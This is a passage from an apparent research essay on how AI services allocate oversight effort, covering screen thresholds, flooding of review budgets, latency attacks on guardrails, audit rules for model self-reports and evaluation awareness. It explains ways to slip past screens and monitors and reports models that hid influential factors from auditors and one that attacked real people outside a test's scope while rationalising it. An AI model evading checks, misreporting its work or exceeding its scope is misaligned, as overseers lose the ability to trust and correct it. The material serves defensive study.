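These results describe the worst case for a decision-maker who doesn't randomize, facing people who know every earlier rule in full, so they don't show that a chat service should publish its thresholds. Shao and colleagues leave the randomized case open. They also count all mistakes equally, and much of the harm in their examples falls on qualified people who guess wrong. A developer would benefit if someone planning an attack prepared for last month's screen. The harm that applies most directly to chat services is to honest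 users, who may keep rewording harmless prompts to suit a classifier that the developer has already replaced.

A developer can also hide the outcome of each check, and this may matter more than hiding the rule. CAPS kept its profile secret but let passengers see whether it had selected them, which was all a group needed to know. In Anthropic's cascade, the second check clears nearly everything it receives, so a user who gets an ordinary answer can't easily tell whether the second check ran.

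### What carries over to AI services

None of these studies tested a chat service, so the comparison rests on how the systems work. One difference favors the developer. The airport system scored the passenger, so a harmless trip revealed how it would treat the same person during a later attack. A screen that scores text reacts mainly to the content, so a harmless prompt reveals little about how it would score a harmful one. To learn more, a user has to send text close to the real request, which gives the developer evidence. The airport case is more like checks that depend on the account. If a service checks trusted accounts less, someone can use an account harmlessly for weeks to find out how the service treats it.

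Repeated attempts favor the chat user, who can write many versions of a request alone, whereas a terrorist group needed several people. If each version has an independent 90% chance of being escalated, the screen has a 65% chance of missing at least one of ten versions. The real chance may be much lower, because the versions share a meaning and a good screen will tend to catch or miss them together. The risk of failure is also less likely to deter a chat user. Martonosi and Barnett's attackers gave up because failure would have had serious consequences for them, while a chat user who expects to fail may lose only a few minutes or a cheap account. Charging for blocked requests, as Anthropic does in some cases, makes each attempt more expensive.

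Users learn more from each attempt when they can see how the system responds. A refusal shows that some check flagged the exchange, and a notice that the service has switched models shows this even more clearly. A delay could show that a second check ran, even if that check found no problem. A developer can make delays less revealing by running the second check while the model is already writing, or by making response times depend less on which checks ran. Hiding refusals and switches is harder to justify, because honest users need to know why they got a different answer and how to correct a mistake.

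A service that keeps records across sessions can use repeated attempts as evidence that someone is testing its screen. Suppose, for illustration, that the screen flags 10% of a tester's prompts and 1% of an ordinary user's. A single flag is weak evidence, but the service could look more closely at any account with three flags.

| Prompts the service remembers | Testers with three or more flags | Ordinary users with three or more flags |
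|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 89% | 1.4% |

If the tester spreads 50 prompts evenly over ten accounts that the service doesn't connect, the chance that any of them collects three flags falls from 89% to about 8%. Remembering past flags therefore helps only as far as the service can link accounts, just as the profile would have been harder to beat if it had recognized members of the same group. But people who share a network or a workplace may look connected when they aren't. The calculation also assumes that flags are independent, whereas a nurse who often asks about overdoses will collect them much faster than an average user. Three flags may justify a closer look, but they are weak grounds for a ban.

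A developer could also borrow from exposure control by rotating several screens, so that users learn less about any one of them. This can backfire if the service picks a screen at random for every attempt. If one of three screens would miss a particular disguised request, a single attempt has a one in three chance of getting past, but four attempts have about an 80% chance of getting past at least once. If the service instead keeps each account on the same screen, repeating the request doesn't raise the chance above one in three. As with exposure control, the service sometimes has to use a screen that isn't its best.

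For a model, the repeated trials happen mainly in training, where it can gradually adapt to any check whose verdict affects the reward. A developer can prevent this kind of learning by keeping some checks out of the reward and using them only to measure the model's behavior. But if the developer keeps revising the training until the model passes those checks, their results also shape the model.

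## Driving up the cost of checking, and when more effort does not help

The users in the last two sections wanted their prompts to get less oversight effort. A user can also make harmless or worthless prompts look as if they need the most effort. The developer then pays for checks that find nothing and, if the budget is fixed, has less left for the prompts that matter.

### Why the savings vanish in the worst case

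Spending more effort on some prompts than on others saves compute only while most prompts stop at the first screen. Suppose the screen uses 1 unit of compute per prompt and the check behind it uses 10. If 5% of prompts escalate to the check, the average is 1.5 units per prompt. If all of them escalate, the average is 11, which is more than the 10 units the developer would use by checking every prompt without a screen.

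*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that exploit this gap. Some of the clearest results come from early-exit networks, which stop partway through their calculations once they are confident of an answer. *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) scored how much computation these networks save, from 0 when no images stop early to near 1 when most stop very early. Changes to the images that people would hardly notice cut this score by 90% to 100%. Attacks designed to cause wrong answers had no such effect, so a developer who tested only for errors would have missed the problem. Many of those attacks raised the score, because the networks became confident in the wrong answer and stopped sooner.

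The 2020 study also gave a figure of 1.5 to 5 times for the added delay. According to the survey, this is a multiple of the time an attacker spends on each image, not of the normal delay. When the network ran partly on a small device and partly in the cloud, the attack raised the average delay to about 11 milliseconds on both sets of images. That was a 22-fold increase from 0.5 milliseconds on the set where stopping early had saved more time, and about a 1.5-fold increase from 7.4 milliseconds on the other.

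The survey also describes an attack on guardrails, models that check what other models read and write. The attack made guardrails produce 13 to 63 times as much text and take up to 148 times as long. One malicious document could delay other AI agents that shared the same guardrail.

### Slowing down everyone else

When users share a check, one user's prompts can delay another's. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied a small image classifier that answers when it is confident and otherwise sends the image to a larger model in the cloud. Slightly altering the images raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%.

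That only doubles the work, but it can use up all the spare capacity. In the simulation, the service gets 50 requests a second and the cloud model can handle about 36.5. Normally about 46% of requests escalate to the cloud model, which is 23 a second, or 63% of its capacity. If attackers send half of the requests and all of theirs escalate, the cloud model gets 25 a second from them and 11.5 from everyone else, which fills its capacity.

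Queues grow quickly near that point. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait, measured in multiples of the time it takes to handle one request, is

ρ/(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of capacity in use. The wait is 1.7 at 63% of capacity, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. The simulated queue had limited room, so it turned some requests away instead of growing forever. Even so, the delay that only the slowest 1% of honest users' cloud requests exceeded rose about tenfold in the main simulation, and between 2.3-fold and 12.8-fold when requests arrived in other patterns. The attackers did not send any more requests than before.

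### Flooding a fixed review budget

Human reviewers cannot speed up when flags increase. The service described earlier can review 1,000 prompts a day, so it reviews all 500 that look risky. If someone adds 4,500 harmless prompts that also look risky, the reviewers can read only a fifth of the 5,000 flagged prompts. If they choose at random, the chance that they review a given harmful request falls from 100% to 20%, even though the screen still flags it.

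With R reviews and F flagged prompts, the chance that a flagged prompt is reviewed is R/F once F exceeds R. The first 500 extra flags don't lower this chance, because the service has spare reviews. After that, each doubling of the flagged total halves it. If a developer runs reviewers at full capacity to avoid waste, there are no spare reviews, and extra flags lower the chance immediately.

Reviewing the highest-scoring prompts first may not help, because reviewers never reach the harmful request if the decoys score higher. Raising the threshold until only 1,000 prompts remain has the same effect, since it removes the lowest-scoring prompts. A news story that leads thousands of people to ask about a poison would produce the same numbers without anyone intending to flood the system.

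### Whether more computation makes a model safer

An attacker who drives up effort also makes the developer check more carefully, which could be expected to add some safety. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They let two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer while attackers tried to mislead them. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as doing arithmetic while ignoring planted instructions, attack success often fell toward zero as the models reasoned longer.

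The researchers also had 40 people attack o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced, then tested the prompts that succeeded at each level on the other levels.

| Measure | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

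The lowest level was clearly the weakest. The top three levels have almost the same percentages in the bottom row, each based on just 80 prompts.

More reasoning helped little when the policy was unclear. An automated attacker could often reword a harmful request so that a useful answer no longer clearly broke the policy, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning effort.

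Zaremba and colleagues also compared cases within each level. At every level but the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model used the most computation than in cases with a typical amount. The extra reasoning may not have caused the failures, because confusing prompts may both lengthen the reasoning and mislead the model. Still, a developer cannot assume that a long review is a good one. The team found that models sometimes got stuck in unproductive loops, and that some attacks worked by distracting them with unrelated work. They also found prompts that made models, mainly o1-mini, reason less, though a monitor could flag unusually short reasoning.

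Whether longer reasoning helps also depends on who can read it. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, varied the reasoning limit of 12 open models from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When they judged only the final answer, longer reasoning raised the share of planted instructions that one model, QwQ-32B, ignored from 35% to about 75%. It made little difference to how often models refused plainly harmful requests. When they judged the reasoning itself, longer reasoning made results worse. For another model, R1-Qwen-14B, the share of cases in which the reasoning showed no sign of following the planted instruction fell from about 90% to under 20%.

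They explain this with a simple bound. If every token has at least a chance p of revealing something harmful, the chance that L tokens reveal something is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at 1 in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. How much it matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has leaked even if the final answer leaves it out, but a planted instruction that the model reasons about and does not follow may do no harm.

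In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) concluded that extra computation mostly helps models that already cope fairly well with the kind of input an attacker has altered. They started from the OpenAI results on altered images, where the most reasoning cut attack success only from 46% to 39%. In their own tests, longer reasoning did little for an open model's accuracy on altered images until they retrained the part that processes images to resist such changes. After that, it helped considerably. A reviewer that misreads a disguised prompt will therefore probably gain little from thinking longer.

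### Results from 2026

Newer models show the same unevenness. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests requests whose harmful purpose a model must infer from a long text. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) had AI agents shop in simulated online stores that used sponsored listings, hidden costs and similar methods to steer them away from the best product. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) measures how often planted instructions take over an agent.

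| Test and model | What the figure measures | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered harmful purpose, GPT-oss-120b | Safe responses | 27.0% | 64.6% | 80.4% |
| Steering by a store, GPT-5.6-Sol | Best product bought | 51.7% | – | 90.0% |
| Steering by a store, GPT-5.5 | Best product bought | 11.7% | 50.0% | 48.3% |
| Planted instructions, GPT-5.6-Terra | Successful attacks | 19.4% | 18.3% | 17.6% |

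Effort helped most where a model had to combine scattered facts, as a reviewer of a long conversation must. Raising effort from medium to high still improved results there, but it more than doubled the length of the reasoning. More effort barely helped against planted instructions.

Li and colleagues also built a harder store with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. At high effort, GPT-5.6-Sol found the best product in 90% of attempts when the store did not steer it and in none of 50 attempts when the store did. In all 50, the agent had plenty of computation but never went past the first page, so it examined only products that the store had chosen to show first. The success rate rose to 80% with a procedure that made the agent settle what the user wanted before browsing and verify its choice before buying. Similarly, telling a safety reviewer what to examine may help more than additional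 computation.

More effort can also make individual cases worse even when average results improve. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), all eight models failed some computer tasks at their highest effort that they had solved at their lowest. The comparison uses single runs, so chance explains some of these reversals. Still, a developer who escalates a case improves the odds of a correct result but may get a worse one.

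### Capping the cost of each case

The simplest defense against runaway computation is a hard limit on how much any one case can use. In their survey, Gu and colleagues favor limits over trying to detect attacks, because a limit works even when an attack goes undetected. Three detectors tested against one attack on reasoning models missed at least 98% of cases. A model may ignore a request to keep its reasoning short, so such a request is not a hard limit.

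To save computation, a limit has to come before the step that uses a lot of it. The survey gives the example of image software that caps how many objects it reports, but only after it has done the work of sorting through candidates. Similarly, showing reviewers only 100 of 10,000 alerts saves their time but not the computation used to produce the alerts. Limits on separate steps also don't guarantee a limit on the total, because an attacker can stay just within each one. The survey found no defense that had been shown to hold across a whole system.

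Caps hurt honest users who send long or difficult prompts. A nurse's detailed case history may need more review than a one-line question, and a reviewer that stops halfway is more likely to misjudge it. Training can reduce the need for caps. In one study in the survey, retraining early-exit language models removed almost all of the slowdown but lowered their accuracy on ordinary inputs by 8 to 18 percentage points.

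### Budgets for each account

A developer can also limit how much of the shared budget each account uses. Suppose all 4,500 decoys come from one account and the other 500 flagged prompts come from 500 other accounts. If reviewers take one prompt from each account before returning to any account, they read all 500 of the other prompts, as they did before the flood, and still have 500 reviews for the flooding account.

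Per-account limits fail when the attacker has many accounts. At 26 cents per US phone check, the price the Cambridge researchers found, 4,500 accounts would cost about $1,170. In the *GateDrain* simulations, Gu and colleagues split 25 attackers into 250 identities, each of which sent few enough cloud requests to stay under its limit. When the system reserved capacity for verified users and served them first, only 0.1% of their cloud requests took longer than 100 milliseconds, compared with 90.5% for honest unverified users. Adding a combined limit on all unverified users reduced delays for everyone, but according to the survey it raised the share of honest unverified users' requests that the cloud rejected from 2.8% to 52.1%.

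In that system, a user whose request is rejected still gets the small model's slightly less accurate answer. The same design would be dangerous in a safety cascade, where escalation is an obstacle to the user. If prompts went through unreviewed once an account had used up its reviews, an attacker would send decoys first and the harmful request last. The limit should therefore be on how many flagged prompts an account can have answered without review. People whose ordinary work triggers flags, like the nurse, will reach that limit first, so they need a way to get it raised.

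### Reviewing the most harmful cases first

When there isn't enough budget for everything, a developer can put first the cases where a mistake would do the most damage. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, work out the best order for two levels of effort when every upgrade costs the same. Each case's priority is

w × Δ

where w is the harm a failure would cause and Δ is how much the extra effort improves the chance of success. Suppose a failure on one prompt would do 10 units of harm and a review raises the chance of preventing it by 5 percentage points. Its priority is 0.5. A prompt with only 2 units at stake but a 40-point improvement has a priority of 0.8 and should go first.

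In tests on software repairs, the hardest tasks tended to gain least from more computation, with a correlation of −0.78 between difficulty and gain. Many of those tasks failed no matter how much computation was used. A rule that gives the most effort to the tasks that look hardest can therefore waste much of the budget even when nobody is gaming it.

He et al. could not predict Δ in advance, so they ranked tasks by predicted harm alone. This raised success on the most consequential repairs from 19.4% under random assignment to 51.1%, at the same total cost and with no change in overall accuracy. The small model that predicted harm from the task description identified 39 of the 44 most consequential tasks and rated the other five as medium. But more than half of the tasks it rated most consequential were not.

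Nobody in these tests was trying to mislead the predictor, but a user who writes the description can make a decoy sound catastrophic or a dangerous request sound trivial. Prioritizing by harm also subjects honest people who work on dangerous subjects to more scrutiny and longer waits, while errors affecting everyone else get less attention.

### When the budget runs out

Any fixed budget needs a rule for flagged prompts that nobody has time to review. In the flood of 5,000, suppose that five of the original 500 flagged prompts are harmful and that reviewers always judge correctly. If they review 1,000 prompts chosen at random, they catch one harmful prompt on average. The 4,000 left over would then contain the other four harmful prompts, 396 honest prompts, and 3,600 decoys.

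| Rule for unreviewed prompts | Harmful requests answered | Effect on honest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer them | 4 | None |
| Refuse them | 0 | 396 refused |
| Hold them for review | 0 | 396 delayed |

Holding prompts for review can delay them for days. Even if the flood lasts only one day, the reviewers start the next day with 4,000 prompts waiting. A new flagged prompt then waits about four days, which for most users of a chat service is as bad as a refusal. Since 500 more flagged prompts arrive each day, the backlog takes eight days to clear.

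If the service answers unreviewed prompts, a flood of prompts helps people who want harmful answers. If it refuses unreviewed prompts, anyone who wants to disrupt the service can use a flood to get honest users refused.

A developer can limit both problems by refusing unreviewed prompts only on the most dangerous subjects. Suppose all five harmful requests are about biological weapons, and 50 of the 495 honest flagged prompts are about related biology. Refusing only the unreviewed biology prompts still stops the four unreviewed harmful requests, but it turns away about 40 honest prompts instead of 396. A larger flood could raise that number to at most 50, because only 50 of the honest flagged prompts are about biology.

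## When a model's own report decides how closely it is checked

A model's account of its own work can also serve as the allocation signal. Someone reviewing a hiring recommendation may want to know which facts about the candidates drove it, and asking the model is the quickest way to find out. Testing the model's answer takes many more queries, so a reviewer with a limited budget tests some claims and trusts the rest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied what happens when the reviewer spends that budget on whatever the model reports as most important. (This is a different group from the one behind RerouteGuard.) Under that rule, a model that tries to maximize its score may do best by reporting that none of the facts mattered.

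### How the verifier scores a report

The verifier splits the input into m factors, such as the paragraphs of a text or the numbers in a math problem. The model answers the question and gives each factor j a rating p_j from 0 (no influence) to 1 (decisive). The verifier tests a rating by replacing that factor, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the answer changes. The factor's true influence, Δ_j, is the probability that a replacement changes the answer. The verifier makes only n replacements, usually three, so it estimates Δ_j with D_j, the share of replacements that changed the answer.

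Each checked factor scores

−(p_j − D_j)²

The best possible score is 0. Averaged over the luck of which replacements the verifier draws, the score is

−(p_j − Δ_j)² − c_j, where c_j = Δ_j(1 − Δ_j)/n

The term c_j is a noise penalty that no report can avoid once a check happens. If the true influence is 0.5 and the verifier makes three replacements, the estimate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so even a perfect report incurs an average penalty of 0.083. If the true influence is 0 or 1, every replacement gives the same result and the penalty is zero.

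When the model's report doesn't affect which factors the verifier checks, it doesn't affect the noise penalty either, and a truthful report scores best. Zhang and colleagues call this scoring method the Counterfactual Brier Score, after the Brier score, a standard way of scoring forecasts.

In their hiring example, one candidate is a 28-year-old white man who is punctual and has three years' experience. The other is a 35-year-old Black woman who is five minutes late but has five years' experience. The job calls for both punctuality and strong qualifications, and the model answers that the man is more likely to get it. The last column of the table gives each factor's chance of being checked if the verifier checks only one, chosen with probability proportional to its rating.

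| Factor | Model's rating | True influence | Loss if checked | Chance of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (race, gender, age) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 5% |
| Behavior (lateness) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 | 35% |
| Context (job requirements) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 45% |
| Qualifications (experience) | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Wording of the question | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 | 15% |

### Why silence pays

Checking in proportion to the ratings seems sensible, because it directs effort to the claims that matter most. With a budget of k checks, the expected number of checks on factor j is k·p_j/Σp, and the model's expected score is

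−Σ (k·p_j/Σp)·[(p_j − Δ_j)² + c_j]

Under this rule, a report that rates everything at zero triggers no checks, so it scores 0, the highest possible score. A truthful report triggers checks and incurs the noise penalty on them. A false zero would lower the score if the verifier checked it, but the verifier never checks zeros.

Zhang and colleagues say that a rational agent would therefore rate everything at zero in the hiring example. But truthful ratings would do equally well there, because the influences they give are all 0 or 1 and there is no noise penalty. Rating everything at zero does strictly better only when some influence lies between 0 and 1. If replacing the job requirements and rewording the question each changed the answer half the time, the truthful rating for each would be 0.5, and the model would lose 0.083 on average from a single check, compared with nothing if it rated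 everything at zero.

Even if a verifier treats an all-zero report as suspicious, a model can avoid the penalty in other ways. The rule spends its whole budget on factors with positive ratings. If a model gives a positive rating only to a factor whose effect is certain, every check goes to that factor and finds nothing wrong, while the uncertain factors go unchecked.

### Why a bonus for reporting fails

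An obvious repair is to pay for claims. Suppose the model earns a bonus B each time the verifier checks a factor that it reported. For a factor with no influence, the payoff from a check is then

B − p_j²

With B at 0.25, a false rating of 0.3 earns 0.16 whenever the verifier checks it, while a truthful rating of zero earns nothing. Any false rating below √B, here 0.5, earns a positive reward when checked, because the bonus for attracting a check is larger than the squared penalty for exaggerating.

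With the bonus that Zhang and colleagues used, the best ratings for identity and qualifications in the hiring example were about 0.39. A model that gave these ratings would falsely report that race, gender and age had influenced its answer.

### Reserving some checks

The repair that works is an audit floor. The verifier reserves a share α of its budget for checks that ignore the report and spends the rest in proportion to the ratings:

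expected checks on factor j = α·k/m + (1 − α)·k·p_j/Σp

This doesn't increase the total number of checks. With five factors and a 10% floor, each factor gets at least 0.02k checks. (The paper's worked example gives 0.1k, which doesn't match its formula.) That is enough in the hiring example, where a model now loses 0.04k on average by staying silent and still loses nothing by telling the truth.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the truth scores higher than an all-zero report whenever

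α·ΣΔ_j²/m > (1 − α)·ΣΔ_jc_j/ΣΔ_j

The left side is how much a model loses to the reserved checks when it falsely reports zeros. The right side is how much it loses when it reports truthfully, because the checks its report attracts are noisy. The budget k cancels out, so noisier checks require a higher floor, but fewer checks do not. The table applies the condition to an input with five factors, two of which matter equally.

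| True influence of each of the two factors | Floor needed with 3 replacements per check | Floor needed with 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 77% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 4% | 0.4% |

Zhang and colleagues call the required floor small, and 10% was enough in almost all of their test cases. The table shows that the floor can be much larger when factors matter only some of the time. A verifier could lower the floor without extra queries by running a tenth as many checks with ten times as many replacements in each.

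The theorem compares truthful reporting only with full suppression. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove a truthful report does better than every partial distortion. In some cases, a truthful report does worse. Suppose the two factors have an influence of 0.5, with one check of three replacements and a floor of 50%, which is above the 45% that the theorem requires. An all-zero report loses 0.067 on average, and a truthful report loses 0.058. But a report that is truthful about those two factors and adds a false rating of 0.1 for identity loses only 0.056, because the false rating moves some checks from the noisy factors to one with a predictable result.

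The gain is small, and it is zero if every influence is exactly 0 or 1. That may be why Zhang and colleagues found that, once the floor reached 10%, truthful reporting did better than every partial distortion they tried on their own data.

A standard correction from survey statistics, which they don't use, would remove this gain as well. The verifier divides each penalty by the chance that the factor would be checked, so a penalty on a factor with a 2% chance counts 50 times. The expected penalty is then the same as if the verifier had checked everything, which makes the truth the single best report. Every factor still needs some minimum chance of being checked, because no weight can make up for a zero chance. The correction also makes individual scores vary a lot.

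### What a simulated agent did

Zhang and colleagues tested what a perfect optimizer would report under each audit rule. They took 4,000 records of which factors had affected a language model's answer, and used a program to search for the highest-scoring report under each rule.

| Audit rule | Factors rated truthfully | Falsely rated zero | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the ratings | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
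| In proportion, plus a bonus | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
| Same chance regardless of the ratings | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With a 10% floor, the agent was truthful about roughly 98% of factors. The 63.1% in the first row were probably factors whose true rating was zero, because the agent inflated exactly the same share under the bonus, which rewards false claims about factors with no influence. If so, the agent concealed every factor that mattered, though in some of these cases the truth may have scored just as well.

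On a sample of 600 records, Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with two other scores that, like this one, reward honesty when the report can't affect the checks. Proportional checks led the agent to suppress 39.7% of factors under one score and 26.1% under the other. A 10% floor brought truthful reporting to 98.4% under both.

### What language models did

Five language models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families then chose from a menu of reports, including the truth, all zeros and inflated ratings. When the menu showed the expected reward for each option, the models overwhelmingly chose all zeros if checks were proportional to the report, and the truth if checks did not depend on it. This is weak evidence of strategic behavior, because their instructions were to pick the option with the highest reward shown.

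Without the rewards, the models had to work out the best choice from a description of the rule, and they adapted much less, even though they were told that the verifier would almost never check factors rated zero. They also chose the truth much less often, so their failure to exploit the rule doesn't mean they were honest.

Repeated feedback had more effect. When models saw their running total after each round of a game, proportional checks led to more suppression and less accurate reports. The pattern was clearer for the two strongest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which played 20 rounds. The gap between the two rules appeared early and lasted. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence of the direction of the effect, but not of where behavior would eventually settle. Training could supply far more feedback than 20 rounds.

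A model can also hide a factor by mistake. In one case, Helen and John both faced difficult math questions in an interview. Helen did badly, John did well, and the model correctly answered that John was good at math. Replacing details in the prompt showed that the answer depended on gender, qualifications and the wording of the question. The model had rated gender and qualifications at zero and given high ratings to two factors that had no effect. Checking factors in proportion to their ratings would have put about 94% of the effort into those two. It would have exposed those two ratings as false but missed the role of gender.

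With a 10% floor and one check per case, the verifier would check gender in about one such case in 50. That is too rare to correct most individual reports, but over thousands of decisions the checks would reveal a pattern.

Even a full check can miss factors that influence the model, because the verifier changes only one at a time. If two paragraphs both contain the answer, removing either one alone doesn't change the model's response, so both appear to have no influence.

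### Confidence, difficulty and length of reasoning

The same problem can arise with any signal a model produces about its own work. Zhang and colleagues cite research on peer grading, where the chance of a spot check can depend on the grade a student reports.

A reviewer might use a model's stated confidence, checking every answer given with less than 90% confidence and a random share of the others. The model can then avoid checks by exaggerating its confidence. Suppose the reviewer scores confidence with the same squared penalty, applied only to checked answers, and the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it reports 60%, it is always checked and its average penalty is 0.24, because a single answer is either right or wrong. If it reports 95%, its average penalty when checked is 0.36, but it is checked only some of the time. Exaggerating therefore lowers the model's average penalty unless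 the reviewer checks more than about 66% of confident answers. If the reviewer divided each penalty by the chance of the check, checking even 5% of confident answers would be enough to remove this advantage.

When a model declares how hard a task is, what training rewards determines whether it gains by understating or overstating the difficulty. If training penalizes computation, the model does better by calling tasks easy. If training rewards only correct answers and extra computation helps, the model does better by calling everything hard, which increases the computation spent on checking. A developer can test these declarations by having the model repeat a task and counting the failures, but this uses some of the computation the rule was meant to save.

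Length of reasoning is harder to deal with because it isn't a claim that can be true or false, so no score can reward honesty about it. As described earlier, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning sometimes became disproportionately short when OpenAI told it that a monitor was present. If a rule sent only long reasoning to a deeper check, the shortening would reduce scrutiny whether or not the model intended this. A developer could also send unusually short reasoning to the deeper check, along with some exchanges chosen regardless of length.

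### Reasoning that justifies the action

A model's reasoning can also lower scrutiny if it gives an innocent explanation for a harmful action. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks in a simulated network. The test allowed internet access and ran without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real developer's software project and used fake accounts to press for approval. It referred to the people it was attacking as "personas."

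Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated that attack at AISI without internet access. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work given to the model, which suggested or stated that the developer was a real person outside the test. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples.

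Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid arguments that the developer was simulated, but they found no clearly invalid arguments that the developer was real. They call this "motivated reasoning." For example, the model treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the developer was an AI, although human developers also use such files.

This matters for oversight because monitors often rely on a model's reasoning. In a similar incident during Anthropic's testing, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning justified its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues think the bias probably serves to complete the task. They don't show that it was directed at a monitor, so it isn't clearly gaming. Either way, a rule that escalates only suspicious-looking reasoning would miss it.

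Asking a model about an action separately may produce a better signal than the reasoning that accompanies the action. Six of the seven models tested in the recreation often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would cause real harm. But when the team asked only whether the developer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior.

### Noticing a test

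Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer models were also much more likely to recognize that the challenge might be testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended and respect limits. AISI can't tell how much of the improvement comes from that recognition. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

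A model can recognize more than its reasoning shows. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of samples, but when asked afterward about the purpose of the challenge, it identified the challenge as an alignment test in 45%. The question itself may have prompted the idea.

Recognizing that an environment is fake is different from suspecting a behavioral test. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, yet it tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. A model may hold back if it suspects that its conduct is being tested, but be more willing to attack targets it treats as unreal.

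How often models recognize tests also depends on how realistic the tests are. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use.

A model that recognizes a test doesn't always change its behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test had shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic based this on the model's internal activity as well as what it wrote. But cheema points out that the company said little about whether the awareness made behavior better or worse, or by how much.

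A model that can distinguish tests from real use still doesn't know which real exchanges will be checked more closely. To game the allocation rule, it would have to respond to differences in oversight effort between those exchanges, or change the signal that determines how much oversight each one gets. AISI's experiments didn't vary the amount of oversight from one exchange to another. Zhang and colleagues did vary the audit rule, and the behavior they found doesn't require a model to distinguish a test from real use.

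A model that recognizes tests can still distort oversight if a developer uses test results to decide how closely to monitor each model. Suppose a developer monitors Opus 5.5 less than Mythos 5 because Opus 5.5 attacked less often in AISI's challenges. If Opus 5.5 held back only because it recognized the test, it would get less monitoring outside the test, where it might behave worse. Bad behavior in a test is more informative than good behavior, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

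## Staying just below the point where checks begin

If an overseer reviews every prompt that scores above 0.80, a prompt that scores 0.79 is not reviewed. Anyone who knows roughly where the threshold is can aim to score slightly below it. If many people do this, cases pile up just below the threshold. Economists call this *bunching*, and they use it to find out whether people are responding to a tax or a regulation, even when they can't tell which individuals are.

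### How to measure bunching

To measure a pile-up, a researcher has to estimate how many cases would fall below the threshold if it had no effect. The usual method sorts cases into narrow bins, sets aside the bins near the threshold, and fits a smooth curve to the rest. The curve gives the expected number of cases in the bins that were left out, and the *excess mass* is

(observed cases − expected cases) / expected cases

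If the curve predicts 1,000 prompts with scores between 0.75 and 0.80 and the logs contain 1,200, the excess mass is 20%.

This assumes that the distribution would otherwise be smooth. A second rule with the same threshold, or a scorer that favors round numbers, could also cause a bump. Researchers therefore look for a comparison case where the threshold has no consequences.

### Spanish firms near the €6 million line

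In 1995, Spain's tax agency set up a Large Taxpayers Unit to monitor firms with annual revenue above about €6 million. The unit has more auditors per firm than the rest of the agency, and they are better qualified on average. Firms on both sides of the threshold face the same major taxes, paperwork and automated cross-checks, so crossing it mainly increases the effort the agency spends on oversight.

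Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, studied 285,570 yearly records of firms with revenue between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007. They left out a revenue window starting at €5.7 million and raised its upper end until the number of firms missing above the line roughly matched the number of extra firms below it, which happened at €6.53 million. The two numbers should match if firms reported lower revenue to get below the line and none closed down.

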